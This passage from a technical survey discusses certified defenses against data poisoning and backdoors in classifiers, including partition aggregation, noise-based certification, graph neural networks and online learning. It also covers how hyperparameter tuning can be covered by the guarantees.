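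The limits widen quickly, and useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. In Sosnin and colleagues' comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, their method never did better than deep partition aggregation, although the partition method had to train 3,000 models. The guarantee doesn't cover tuning, because the learning rate, the number of passes and the limit on gradient size are fixed inputs.

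Rose and Oprea's backdoor defense averages thousands of models trained on noised samples. With 2% of the training data poisoned, it kept a certified accuracy of over 45% at telling ones from sevens in MNIST, while an older method that adds noise without sampling had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5% poisoning. Their theorem allows any learning algorithm for the individual models, so it would cover tuning each model using only its own sample. It doesn't cover the choice of sample size and noise level, which they set for each dataset. The guarantees also hold only with 99.9% confidence.

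*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) certifies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It adapts deep partition aggregation. A hash assigns each label or link to one partition, so a flipped label can corrupt only one of the voting models.

Each partition of a graph contains very little information. On one citation dataset, an ordinary network was right 78.8% of the time, while plain voting over 80 partitions was right only about 40% of the time. Gosch and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting each network add its own guessed labels and links. They also compared their results with a classifier that ignores links and so can't be harmed by false ones. A certificate against false links is worthless if its certified accuracy is below that classifier's ordinary accuracy.

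The researchers' guarantee covers part of the tuning. They choose each network's best training round using held-back data from that network's own partition, so a poisoned label that affects this choice still corrupts only one vote. The guarantee does not cover the choice of how many partitions to use or how many links to add, which they made for all the networks together after comparing results.

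Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study models that keep learning from incoming data while an attacker watches and adapts. They bound the model's long-run average loss for mean estimation and linear classifiers, but do not certify individual predictions. They choose settings such as the learning rate beforehand, on simulated datasets, by minimizing the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified worst-case loss. This prevents the attacker from influencing the tuning, provided the simulated data resemble the real data.

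### Bringing tuning inside the guarantee

The reasoning behind the all-candidates test also applies to other learners. If a method certifies the same label under every setting on a fixed list, the label is safe whichever setting tuning selects. With five learning rates and four training lengths, this takes 20 certificates. If each one has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2%.

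Another option, which would also work for nearest neighbors, is to tune inside each partition. The user would split the training data by a hash, let each part choose its own k by cross-validation, and take a vote among the parts. An inserted or deleted point could then corrupt only one vote, however it changed that part's k. This would protect a tuned system against deletions, which removal analysis can't do.

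However, each part has little data. A budget of 180 requires a lead of about 360 votes, so the user needs at least 360 parts. With 360 parts, each has about 167 MNIST images, or roughly 17 per digit.
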